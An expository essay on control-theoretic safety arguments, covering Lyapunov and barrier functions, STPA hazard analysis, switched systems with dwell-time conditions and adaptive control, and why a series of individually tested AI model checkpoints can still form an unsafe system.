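# Learning components and the safety assumptions of control theory

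## What do control-based safety arguments assume?

Control theory is the mathematics and engineering of steering a process by measuring it and acting on the measurements. Engineers use it to argue that an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a car's brakes are safe. Any such argument starts from a description of the machine, and its conclusion holds only for machines that fit the description. This was seldom a problem when people wrote controllers as formulas and did not change them, but it becomes one when the machine has a learning component, whose behaviour comes from training and may change through further training or through its inputs.

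Cruise control illustrates the basic terms of control theory. The plant is the process being controlled, which here is the car with its engine, its load and the road under it. The controller compares the measured speed with the speed the driver chose and opens or closes the throttle. The measurement sent back to the controller is called feedback. Plant and controller form a closed loop because each responds to the other. When the car slows on a hill, the controller adds fuel and the car regains speed, even though the controller doesn't measure the slope. A loop can behave badly even when neither part is faulty. If the controller reacts too strongly to a late measurement, it overshoots the chosen speed and then overcorrects, so the car repeatedly speeds up and slows down.

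### Stability and the falling quantity

Let x be the state of the loop, here the difference between the actual speed and the chosen speed, and let dx/dt = f(x), so that the present deviation determines how fast the deviation changes. The chosen speed is the point x = 0. Engineers call this point stable if small disturbances stay small. In exact terms, for every tolerance ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

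|x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

If x(t) also tends to zero, the point is asymptotically stable, so the car stays near its chosen speed and returns to it.

Checking this directly would mean solving the equation from every starting point, which is out of reach for most real machines. The usual way round is a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else nearby, and it must keep falling:

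dV/dt = V′(x) f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction and must end at the bottom, whatever path it takes. An engineer who finds a suitable Lyapunov function V can use the same reasoning to prove that a control loop settles at its equilibrium, without solving the loop's equations.

### What a robust design promises

Nobody knows a plant exactly. The car may carry one person or five, and it may tow a trailer. A robust design is a fixed controller that works for every plant in a stated range. The smallest example is

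dx/dt = ax + u, with u = −kx.

The number a is a property of the plant, u is the controller's action, and the gain k sets how strongly the controller counters a deviation. If a is positive, a deviation grows when nothing counters it, just as a broom balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans. Substituting u gives dx/dt = (a − k)x, so the deviation shrinks if k is larger than a and grows if k is smaller.

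Suppose the engineers know only that a lies between 1 and 3. Any fixed k above 3 will do. Take V = x²; then dV/dt = 2(a − k)x², which is negative for every a in the range. With k = 3.5 the deviation decays at a rate of 2.5 when a = 1 and at a rate of 0.5 when a = 3. Because the same V serves the whole range, a may even wander about inside it, at any speed, and V still falls. (With several state variables a single V of this kind is harder to find and may not exist.)

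The engineers promised stability only for values of a up to 3, so their promise does not cover a = 4. At a = 4, the deviation would double about every 1.4 units of time with k = 3.5. With k = 5 the loop would happen to be stable, but nobody checked that case.

Delays in real loops limit how large k can be. If the measurement arrives 0.2 units of time late, a gain of 3.5 still stabilises every a between 1 and 3, but a gain of 10 stabilises none of them. Designers therefore pick a range of a that they consider realistic, since a wider range can require a higher gain than the delay allows. That range is an assumption about the world, and it doesn't come from the mathematics.

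### The safe set

A control loop can settle and still do damage on the way. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) borrow a distinction from computer science between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. They count asymptotic stability as a kind of liveness and think control theory has given safety much less attention.

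Control-based safety arguments define safety using a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The set consists of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0, for some smooth function h. Such a set is called forward invariant, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses safety and forward invariance as synonyms. Stability is a stronger property, since an asymptotically stable set is always forward invariant. A Lyapunov function V can therefore also prove safety, but Ames and colleagues consider it too strict. It also keeps the state inside every smaller level set of V, so the system could never move away from its target, even when far from danger.

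The basic test is Nagumo's, from the 1940s. Provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge of the set, the set is invariant exactly when

dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

For a machine with a controller, at least one available action must satisfy Nagumo's condition. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which a known action can still prevent harm, and it is smaller than the set of states where no harm has happened yet. A car 20 metres from a wall at 90 kilometres an hour is undamaged but already outside the safe set. The distance left over after an emergency stop is h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the deceleration under full braking. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so dh/dt = 0 and the condition holds with equality.

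Ames and colleagues extend the test from the edge to the whole set. Their condition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, and any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the machine inside the set. Such a controller also draws the state back if noise or modelling errors push it out, so the guarantee tolerates some error.

### Accidents as failures of control

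Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) applies the idea of control to flight crews, maintenance departments and regulators, even though no one has equations for them. Its model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident occurs when the controls on a system, including human and organisational ones, fail to enforce the constraints that keep its behaviour safe, which can happen without anything breaking.

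One of her cases is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of both catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all controls unchanged if any fault occurred. Just after catalyst entered the reactor, as the computer was starting to increase the water flow, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It kept the water at the low rate, as specified, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. The design lacked a constraint that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does.

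Leveson, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, holds that any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of the system. This process model may contain one or two variables for a thermostat and a great many for air traffic control. In her account, accidents most often happen when the process model does not match the actual process.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the theory into a procedure for finding hazards before an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe its four steps in their handbook and apply them to an airliner's automatic wheel brakes.

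1. The analysts state which losses they want to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and which constraints would rule those states out. For the brakes, one hazard is too little deceleration after landing.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back. The crew arms a brake control unit; the unit commands the brakes and receives signals such as wheel speed and weight on the wheels.
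3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because it is present, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. Context decides: automatic braking is necessary on landing and dangerous during take-off.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. During anti-skid braking, for instance, the wheel-speed signal may briefly touch zero. The unit's process model then registers a stationary aircraft, and the unit withholds the brakes while the aircraft is still rolling.

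Leveson and Thomas point out in a handbook footnote that the tuning of an ordinary controller is itself a process model. By that reading, the gain k = 3.5 is a process model, since it encodes the assumption that a stays below 3.5.

### The stationarity assumption

All these arguments rely on the stationarity assumption, which is that the rules governing the plant and controller stay fixed or vary only within limits known in advance. Analysts choose a set F of possible laws for the closed loop and prove that the loop is safe under every law in F. To conclude that the machine is safe, they must also assume that the actual law belongs to F at every moment of operation, because the proof cannot establish this.

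A Lyapunov argument assumes that the system follows the f the engineer wrote down. The product V′(x) f(x) is negative for that f, but a different f needs a new check and perhaps a new V. In the robust design, F is the interval from 1 to 3, together with two conditions that are easy to forget. The gain k must stay at the value the designer chose, and u must keep acting with the same strength and in the same direction.

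In a safe-set argument, the premise enters through the equations of the plant, the available actions and often h itself. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the basic theorem for "the known dynamics", and Ames and colleagues likewise start from given equations. At 25 metres a second on a dry road, where b = 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres to stop. If rain halves b, it needs 78 metres. A car 50 metres from the wall then cannot stop in time, but the dry-road formula for h still gives a value well above zero. The slack in the barrier condition does not help, because the pull back towards the set relies on the same equations.

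STPA has no f, so the premise is harder to see. The diagram from step two shows the channels that exist when the analysts draw it. The contexts in step three are the ones they think of, given how the system is used at the time. The scenarios in step four concern a particular control algorithm and process model. If someone retrains the controller the following month, the diagram and tables stay the same.

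Leveson's STAMP theory does not assume stationarity, but a finished STPA analysis does until someone revises it. Leveson writes that a system is "not a static design", and she expects defences to decay as people adapt their work to pressures of cost and output. She borrows the term asynchronous evolution for accidents in which one part of a system changes and the others do not follow. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the earlier rocket's inertial reference software. The designers of early implanted pacemakers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later implanted them in children. In step four of STPA, analysts look explicitly for control algorithms that become inadequate over time, and the handbook adds a method for monitoring the assumptions behind an analysis.

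Learning components make that revision more important. People decided to use pacemakers in children, and someone could have told the engineers, but a trained component may change its behaviour without anyone making a comparable decision that could be reported. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe that traditional hazard analysis worked best for systems that "do not learn, adapt, or develop new capabilities". They consider STPA better suited to AI, though they have not yet fully addressed systems that modify their own training.

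### Five kinds of change

Five kinds of change can carry a closed loop outside the set F, and they act on different parts of it.

- The plant drifts. Brakes wear, roads get wet, and a moves from 3 to 4. This is the oldest of the problems and the one that robust design addresses, up to the edge of its range.
- The controller adjusts its own parameters during operation, so that the fixed k becomes a k that varies with time. If a known rule governs the adjustment, an analyst can treat k as one more state variable and recover a larger loop with fixed laws, which is the route that adaptive control takes.
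- A developer installs a new checkpoint, that is, another saved version of a trained model's weights, the numbers that training sets. It may come from full retraining or from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. One controller replaces another at a stroke, and the equations of the loop do not predict when or how, because the training happens outside it.
- The component adapts in context. Its weights stay the same, but its current input or its stored notes alter what it does, and a comparison of the weights before and after would reveal no difference. An analyst could again count the notes as part of the state, though for a model that reads free text the number of possible states is far too large to check one by one.
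- The environment responds to the model. A navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers down it and fills it. Researchers speak of performative prediction when deploying a model changes the data it predicts. In the small equation above, a would then depend on k, and a range for a that engineers measured before they installed the controller might no longer hold afterwards.

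## Can a series of safe versions make an unsafe system?

Developers usually test a new checkpoint before it replaces the old one. Even if every test is sound and each version would be safe running unchanged from then on, the series can be unsafe, because each version starts from the state the previous one left behind. Control theorists call such a loop a switched system, which has several fixed laws and a schedule that determines which one applies at each moment.

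### Two stable versions, one unstable sequence

Let the state x consist of two numbers, p and q, which measure two deviations from target. Two versions of a controller give the closed loops x(t+1) = A1 x(t) and x(t+1) = A2 x(t), with

```
A1 = | 0.5  2   |        A2 = | 0.5  0   |
     | 0    0.5 |             | 2    0.5 |
```

Version 1 halves q and replaces p with 0.5p + 2q. Version 2 halves p and replaces q with 2p + 0.5q. If version 1 runs alone from p = 0 and q = 1, the next values of p are 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.625, and p then approaches zero. Version 2 behaves the same way with p and q exchanged. If both deviations start no larger than 1, neither version alone takes either of them past 2.5, so both versions comfortably pass a danger limit of 10.

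Now let the versions alternate at every step, again from (0, 1). The state goes to (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), then (9, 2.125), then (4.5, 19.06), and is past the limit at the fourth step. Multiplying the matrices covers every starting point at once (the right-hand matrix acts first):

```
A2·A1 = | 0.5×0.5 + 0×0    0.5×2 + 0×0.5 |  =  | 0.25  1    |
        | 2×0.5 + 0.5×0    2×2 + 0.5×0.5 |     | 1     4.25 |
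```

The long-run growth factor is the larger root of s² − 4.5s + 0.0625 = 0, where 4.5 is the sum of the diagonal entries and 0.0625 is the determinant. That root is about 4.49, so the state grows by about that factor every two steps.

Under version 1, the deviation q affects the deviation p, but p does not affect q. Under version 2, p affects q instead. Neither version alone has a feedback loop between the two deviations, but alternating between the versions creates one. If both matrices had their 2 in the same corner, influence would run in only one direction, and any order of versions would be safe. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, gives the general result of this kind for continuous time.

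The growth disappears if each version runs for longer. After five steps of each:

```
A1^5 = | 0.031  0.625 |        A2^5·A1^5 = | 0.001  0.020 |
       | 0      0.031 |                    | 0.020  0.392 |
```

The larger root is now 0.39, so the state shrinks to 39% of its size over each ten-step cycle. Four steps of each are not quite enough.

| Steps per version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
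| Growth per full cycle | 4.49 | 4.12 | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

Conversely, Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, point out that careful switching between versions that are all unstable can produce a stable system. For example, at each step one version might double p and cut q to a tenth, while the other does the reverse. Each version diverges on its own, but alternating them shrinks both deviations to a fifth of their size every two steps.

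### One Lyapunov function for every version

Each version in the example has a Lyapunov function of its own, which is why each passes its test. The first classic remedy is to demand a common one, a single V that falls under all of them:

V(A1 x) < V(x) and V(A2 x) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0.

If every version decreases the same Lyapunov function V, then V falls at every step, whatever order the versions run in. The robust design of dx/dt = ax + u already relied on a shared V.

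A1 and A2 have no common V, because if they had one, the state would go to zero even under a schedule that makes it grow. If the cross-influence is weakened by replacing the 2 in both matrices with a positive number c below 0.75, p² + q² is a common V. It falls at every step under both versions, so the versions can safely alternate in any order. Alternating at every step makes the state grow when c is above 0.75.

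Lin and Antsaklis show that stable linear systems always share a V if their matrices commute, meaning that the product doesn't depend on the order. Any schedule is then equivalent to a long run of version 1 followed by a long run of version 2, and the state decays during both. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, extend this to a wider algebraic class that still guarantees a common quadratic V.

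Shorten and colleagues explain that every family of linear systems that is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching has a common Lyapunov function. Requiring one therefore doesn't exclude any such family. The function can still be hard to find. Standard software searches efficiently for quadratic functions, but some stable families have no quadratic common Lyapunov function, and the level curves of the function they do have can be arbitrarily complicated.

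If a developer fixes V before the first release and rejects any checkpoint that fails to lower it, no combination of accepted checkpoints can diverge, so each version can be tested separately. However, V must suit versions nobody has trained yet, and a good checkpoint may fail the test. Similarly, if every version keeps the state inside the same safe set, so does any sequence of them, but if each has its own set, one version may leave the state outside the next one's set.

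### Waiting long enough between switches

The second remedy restricts the schedule. A dwell time is a minimum interval between consecutive switches. Suppose that under any one version the size of the state after t steps is at most κρ^t times its initial size. Here ρ, below 1, sets the rate of decay, and κ, at least 1, allows for a temporary rise before the decay wins. A version that runs for τ steps then shrinks the state if κρ^τ < 1, which means

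τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) uses this bound. For A1 and A2 we can take ρ = 0.7 and κ = 4.41. The formula then gives 4.2, so a dwell time of five steps is enough. A direct calculation also shows that any run of five or more steps shortens the state by at least 37%, so every schedule with that dwell time is stable, including irregular ones.

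A fixed dwell time has an awkward consequence, which is that nobody may withdraw a bad version early. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed the rule. They allow N switches in an interval of length T as long as

N ≤ N0 + T/τ.

The number τ is the average dwell time, and N0, the chatter bound, permits occasional bursts. To see why this works, give each version its own Lyapunov function, falling at least as fast as e^(−2λt) while that version runs. At a switch the argument moves from one function to another, and the value may jump by at most a factor μ. After N switches in time T, the value is at most μ^N e^(−2λT) times where it began. Substituting the limit on N leaves a constant factor μ^N0 for the bursts, multiplied by an exponential that decays whenever

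τ > ln μ / (2λ).

Hespanha and Morse also give a rule that can keep switching slow on average without a timer. A supervisor replaces the current controller only when another controller's error score is better by a set margin, so that it doesn't keep switching between two nearly equal controllers.

Both theorems have conditions that are easy to overlook. The versions must share one target and common values of μ and λ. If each version settles more slowly than the last and the rate approaches zero, no fixed τ meets the theorems' conditions. A dwell time that guarantees stability as a fixed minimum may also fail to guarantee it as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. Decay must also be exponential. In *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, Tanwani (2022) constructs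 two stable nonlinear systems for which no dwell time is long enough. Their motion slows down near the target, so an orbit a tenth the size takes ten times as long. For any dwell time, there is therefore an orbit small enough for the state to circle forever.

### Slow compared with what?

Some loops drift continuously instead of jumping. Let dx/dt = A(t)x, and suppose that the system would be stable if A froze at any of its values. This alone does not make the drifting system stable, but it does if A changes slowly enough. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, give a short proof. At each moment, choose a positive definite matrix P(t) that solves

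AᵀP + PA = −Q

for a fixed positive definite Q, and take V = xᵀPx. If P were constant, dV/dt would be −xᵀQx. Because P moves, there is an extra term:

dV/dt = xᵀ(−Q + dP/dt)x.

V still falls as long as dP/dt stays smaller in size than the smallest eigenvalue of Q.

"Slowly" therefore means slowly relative to the loop's own rate of recovery. With a single variable and dx/dt = −λx, setting Q = 1 gives P = 1/(2λ), and the condition requires that λ not fall, as a fraction of itself, faster than 2λ per unit of time. The law may not weaken much during the time the state needs to settle. (With one variable this is stricter than necessary, since any λ that stays above a positive limit is enough.) A controller that changes every day is slow for a room that reaches its temperature in minutes, but fast for a system that takes a month to recover.

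### Learned controllers that change during operation

In recent work, Nakamura and colleagues keep learning within these limits by letting an algorithm choose among a finite list of controllers. After each step, the algorithm calculates how well every candidate would have performed under the same disturbances and shifts its preference towards the better ones. A separate filter blocks any change until the dwell time has passed. The bound on the state holds for every sequence of choices the learner could propose, so a badly trained learner can worsen performance but not destabilise the system. However, the candidates are fixed and must all be stabilising, with known κ and ρ, and the learner needs enough knowledge of the plant to replay the disturbances.

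Two other papers assume less knowledge. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) treats plants with unknown dynamics and computes a minimum dwell time from data for each pair of operating modes. Its algorithm uses a fallback controller while data on a mode are scarce. The learned controllers are stable only with high probability. In *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026), some candidate controllers may destabilise the plant, so the interval between switches also serves to collect enough measurements to recognise a bad controller and identify the plant.

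Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, come closest to installing new checkpoints, since they replace the weights of a neural controller while it operates. They impose no minimum dwell time. Their rule allows a swap when the state is small enough for the new controller's gain, meaning the most by which it can amplify what it receives:

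(plant gain) × (controller gain + 1) × (size of the state) ≤ r.

Each update has its own allowance r. In Saccani and colleagues' experiments, the squares of these allowances must have a finite sum, so later updates must be gentler or be delayed until the system is in a calmer state. In 50 simulated runs, two robots passed through a narrow valley while the algorithm attempted an update every tenth of a second. The average control cost was 35% lower than with a controller trained beforehand and not updated, and 40% lower when sudden shocks hit the robots. The proof requires a plant that is already stable, or that a simpler controller has stabilised, and a valid upper bound on the plant's gain. Saccani and colleagues leave errors in the plant model to later work.

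### What carries over between checkpoints

Applying this to software updates requires defining the state x, which is whatever the old version changed and the new version inherits. The weights are not part of x, because the update replaces them.

- Users' habits. People who stopped checking an assistant's answers because one version was reliable go on not checking after the update.
- Stored data, such as an agent's notes, a customer database or code that an earlier version wrote.
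- Other software that people adjusted to the old version, such as a filter whose threshold matches its typical scores.

A news service could reproduce the two-matrix example. Let p be readers' taste for sensational stories and q the share of such stories in the archive. One version recommends heavily from the archive, so q drives p. The next version fills the archive according to clicks, so p drives q. Both p and q might fade under either version alone, and a tester who ran each version from a fresh start would see nothing wrong.

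A sequence of safe versions is as safe as its members if nothing carries over from one version to the next. Suppose a program translates single sentences for strangers, keeps no records and has no influence on what people send next. Each version then starts from the same state as in its test. A full reset at every update would have the same effect, but it would have to include the users, and few developers can return users to their earlier state.

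Reinstalling an old version does not restore the old state either. In the example, ten alternating steps from a start in the worst direction make the state about 1,800 times its original size, and version 1 alone needs 17 steps to return it to that size. Even a single handover can push the state past the danger limit. If the limit is 4 instead of 10, each version passes on its own from any start with deviations up to 1, but one step of each takes (0, 1) to (1, 4.25), which exceeds the limit.

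*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to extend the theory to AI agents. Eslami and Yu count an agent's memory as part of the state and treat its changes of strategy as switches. Continuous adaptation reduces the decay rate in their condition, so an agent that adapts quickly must switch less often. If adaptation halves the decay rate, the required average dwell time doubles. In a small simulated system without adaptation or delay, the formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable at about 1.2. But they concede that the necessary bounds may be hard to verify for large language models.

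Users' habits are even harder to measure. A developer who ships a checkpoint every five hours, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor have done, can measure how quickly a server recovers from an update. But estimating κ and ρ for users' reliance on the tool would take weeks of observation, and new versions released in that time would disturb the measurement. Developers also ship updates to change behaviour, so the versions may not share a target, in which case a dwell time can guarantee at most that the state stays bounded. If developers train new versions on data that earlier ones influenced, the schedule itself depends on x, and whether such retraining converges is a separate question.

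One counterexample is enough to refute the inference from "every version passed" to "the sequence is safe", and the analogy provides one. It does not give a safe release interval for any product. Developers could test a new checkpoint better by starting it from the state the old one actually produced, including its stored notes and experienced users, and observing for at least as long as the slowest of these takes to settle.

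## How does adaptive control guarantee stability while the controller changes?

A control theorist may object that learning breaks no assumption, because the controller learns by a fixed rule. If an adjustable gain k is treated as part of the state, the stationarity assumption holds for the enlarged loop, and a Lyapunov proof can proceed.

The objection is correct, and adaptive control is based on it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the autopilots of the 1950s, when fast aircraft met such varied conditions that constant gains suited only a small part of their flight range. The larger loop is harder to analyse than the original, and someone still has to supply facts about the plant for the proof.

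### A gain that tunes itself

Take the small plant dx/dt = ax + u again, but suppose that nobody knows a, not even a range for it. The controller is u = −kx, and the gain now follows a rule of its own, with an adaptation rate g > 0:

dx/dt = (a − k)x
dk/dt = g x².

While there is any deviation, k rises. Once k exceeds a, the deviation shrinks, and k rises more and more slowly.

The old Lyapunov function x² no longer works, because x² grows for as long as k is below a. The remedy is to add a term for the gain:

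V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g),

where k* is any fixed number larger than a. It appears only in the proof, so the controller never needs its value. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = x(dx/dt) + (k − k*)(dk/dt)/g
= (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x²
= −(k* − a)x².

The terms containing k cancel, which is why dk/dt = g x² was chosen. V never rises, so x and k stay bounded. The total rise in k equals g times the integral of x², so that integral is finite. Since x also changes at a bounded rate, x must go to zero.

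Let a = 1, g = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x² = 1 + 2k − k². The deviation grows to a peak of √2 (about 1.41) when k reaches 1, then shrinks to zero as k approaches 1 + √2 (about 2.41).

The final gain of 2.41 implies only that a is less than 2.41. It cannot serve as an estimate of a because it also depends on the initial state. The same plant started from x(0) = 2 settles at a gain of 3.24, and a plant with a = 0 started from x(0) = 2.41 also ends with a gain of 2.41.

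The rule stabilizes plants that the fixed design could not. A constant gain of 3.5 fails at a = 4. If k instead starts at 3.5 and adapts, with x(0) = 1 and g = 1, the deviation peaks at 1.12 and the gain settles at 5.12. In this example a may even vary with time, as long as it stays below some upper bound, because we can then choose k* above that bound in the proof.

There is a price for this. The plant and the controller were both linear, but the larger loop contains the product kx and is nonlinear. The derivative of V is also zero whenever x = 0, whatever the gain, so the proof establishes that x goes to zero without establishing where k ends up. For safety, the more serious cost is the size of the temporary deviation. Whenever k(0) is below a, its peak is

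√(x(0)² + (a − k(0))²/g),

and nobody can calculate that without knowing how large a might be. For a = 1 and the same starting point as before, the adaptation rate makes a large difference:

| Adaptation rate g | Largest deviation | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 11.0 |

If adaptation is slow, the state moves far, possibly out of the safe set, before the gain has adjusted enough. Fast adaptation ends with a gain that would destabilise the loop if measurements arrived 0.2 time units late.

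### Model references, self-tuning and schedules

Engineers usually want more than a return to zero. In model reference adaptive control, they write down a reference model, which describes how they would like the plant to respond to a command r, and the controller adjusts itself until the plant responds that way. Let the plant be dx/dt = ax + bu with b positive, and the reference model dx_m/dt = −2x_m + 2r. The controller is u = −kx + lr. It would reproduce the reference model exactly with gains k* and l* that satisfy

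a − bk* = −2 and bl* = 2.

These are the matching conditions. The designers cannot solve them, since they don't know a and b, but the proof needs only the existence of a solution. The controller measures the error e = x − x_m and applies

dk/dt = g e x, dl/dt = −g e r.

With V = e²/2 + (b/2g)[(k − k*)² + (l − l*)²], the unknown terms cancel as before and dV/dt = −2e². The error goes to zero for any bounded command. Here k* has one particular value that depends on a, so if a drifts, k* changes too and dV/dt gains a term that can be positive. Designers then have to modify the rule, and the error usually stays bounded instead of going to zero.

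In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) simulate this kind of controller on a plant that resembles a single robot joint. Halfway through the run, they cut the joint's damping coefficient from 10 to 0.1, which makes the sluggish joint swing freely. The controller's gains change abruptly, and the joint keeps following its command.

Self-tuning control is less direct. At each step, the controller estimates the plant's parameters from recent data, typically by least squares, and then calculates its action as if the estimates were true. Control theorists call this substitution certainty equivalence. For a plant y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) with a target y*, the action is u = (y* − ây)/b̂, where the hats mark estimates. Stability proofs for self-tuning controllers appeared around 1980, and the Swedish firm ASEA sold such a controller for industrial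 plants as Novatune.

In gain scheduling, engineers calculate good gains in advance for many conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude. The controller measures those conditions and looks up the matching gains instead of learning from errors. Because the engineers already know how the gains will change, the analysis only has to cover that variation, which must be slow enough relative to the loop's response. But a schedule based on speed and altitude cannot adjust the gains for a damaged wing.

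### The MIT rule and its successors

The first widely used rule for adjusting a parameter θ came from Whitaker and colleagues at MIT in 1958. It moves θ in the direction that reduces the present squared error:

dθ/dt = −g e (∂e/∂θ).

This is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It can fail because the plant takes time to respond. Suppose the plant obeys y″ + y′ + y = θr, where the primes mark derivatives with respect to time, r is a constant command and the correct θ is 1. Once ∂e/∂θ has settled at r, the MIT rule becomes dθ/dt = −g r e, and the error obeys

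e‴ + e″ + e′ + g r² e = 0.

The standard test for such equations shows that the error dies out only if g r² is below 1. With g = 0.5, the loop is stable for a command of 1 and unstable for a command of 2. The rule keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections have already begun to remove, and a larger command makes each correction larger.

In the 1960s, several researchers reversed the order of design. They chose V first, including a term for the parameter error, and then derived whichever rule makes V fall. For this plant, one such rule is

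dθ/dt = −g r (e/2 + e′).

It also responds to how fast the error is changing, and it is stable for every positive g and every nonzero constant command. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the MIT rule, in hindsight, as using part of a Lyapunov function, because it accounts for the performance error but not the parameter error. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) lists the rule's "unpredictable failure" among the reasons practitioners came to distrust adaptive control.

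### What the designer must know

When sensors measure the plant's whole state, a linear design of this kind requires that the matching conditions hold and that the sign of the gain is known. If sensors measure only an output, the classical proofs assume four facts about the plant.

- **The sign of the gain.** The designer must know whether more control pushes the output up or down. If the first example had dx/dt = ax − u instead, the same rule would give x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Without any control, x would have reached only 2.72 by then.
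- **A bound on the order.** The order is the number of variables that make up the plant's state. The controller needs enough adjustable parameters to match a plant of that order.
- **The relative degree.** This is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the control appears in it. An engine's force acts directly on a car's acceleration, so the relative degree is one for speed and two for position. The simplest adaptation rules work only when it is one.
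- **Minimum phase.** While the controller holds the output on target, nothing else in the loop may grow without limit. The plant y(t+1) = u(t) − 2u(t−1) violates this. Holding y at zero requires u to double at every step, so the output looks perfect until the actuator reaches its limit.

Adaptive control thus assumes facts about the plant's structure instead of the numerical range that a robust design assumes. The set F of permitted laws becomes much larger, but the designer still has to specify it, and the plant can still fall outside it. Researchers have relaxed some of the conditions. Nussbaum showed in 1983 how to design a controller without knowing the sign of the gain, and another family of rules requires the plant's relative degree but not its order. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that some of these extensions lead to very high gains, poor robustness or much more computation.

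### Good tracking with wrong parameters

In the model reference example with a = b = 1, the correct gains are k* = 3 and l* = 2. If the command stays at r = 1, a controller with k = 1.5 and l = 0.5 gives dx/dt = −0.5x + 0.5r, which holds x at exactly 1. The error is then zero, so adaptation stops, even though both gains are wrong and the loop recovers from a disturbance at a quarter of the intended rate. Any other pair with l = k − 1 and k between 1 and 3 also holds x at 1 and stops adaptation at the wrong gains, but the recovery rate varies with k.

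The data cannot separate these pairs because x and r are equal all the time. Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters in a vector φ, here (x, r). The vector is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T.

This condition means that no fixed combination of the signals may stay near zero throughout a window. With x = r = 1, the combination x − r is always zero, so the condition fails. With r = sin 2t, x lags the command by an eighth of a cycle. The smallest eigenvalue of the integral over one period, T = π, is about 0.30, so a single sine wave is enough to identify these two gains. Identifying more parameters generally requires a richer command.

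*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) explains the condition in machine-learning terms. The integral is the curvature of the prediction loss, accumulated over the window. One scalar measurement curves the loss in at most one direction and leaves it flat in all others, so the measurements must vary to give the loss a single minimum. Penalising large parameters also creates a single minimum, but it only selects one of the answers that fit the data equally well and adds no information about the plant. Some methods store informative past measurements so that the controller does not have to keep disturbing the plant to produce new ones.

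Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that tracking does not require persistent excitation, and regard this as a strength. A controller that had to identify its plant before controlling it would be of little use in an aircraft that had just been damaged. Excitation can also conflict with control, since holding a plant steady removes the variation needed to identify its parameters. Even with persistent excitation, parameters can drift into instability when the plant has fast dynamics that the model omits, as Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*.

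A good operating record is therefore limited evidence in a safety argument. Months of accurate tracking show that the gains suit the commands given in those months, but a new kind of command may expose an error that the earlier ones did not.

### Networks that continue to train

The enlarged-state argument also seems to apply to neural networks. Gradient descent is a fixed rule, and an analyst can count the weights, or even the text a model has been given, as state. The difficulty is finding V. In the examples above, the unwanted term in dV/dt was the parameter error multiplied by signals the controller could measure, so an update could cancel it. That works because the unknown parameters enter linearly, whereas the weights in a network's hidden layers enter nonlinearly. Suppose a gain is the product of two weights, k = w₁w₂, and should equal 3. The pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) are both correct,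 but their average, (2, 2), gives 4. An error term for the weights, like the earlier (k − k*)², therefore has no single correct target, and no amount of data can distinguish one correct pair from another.

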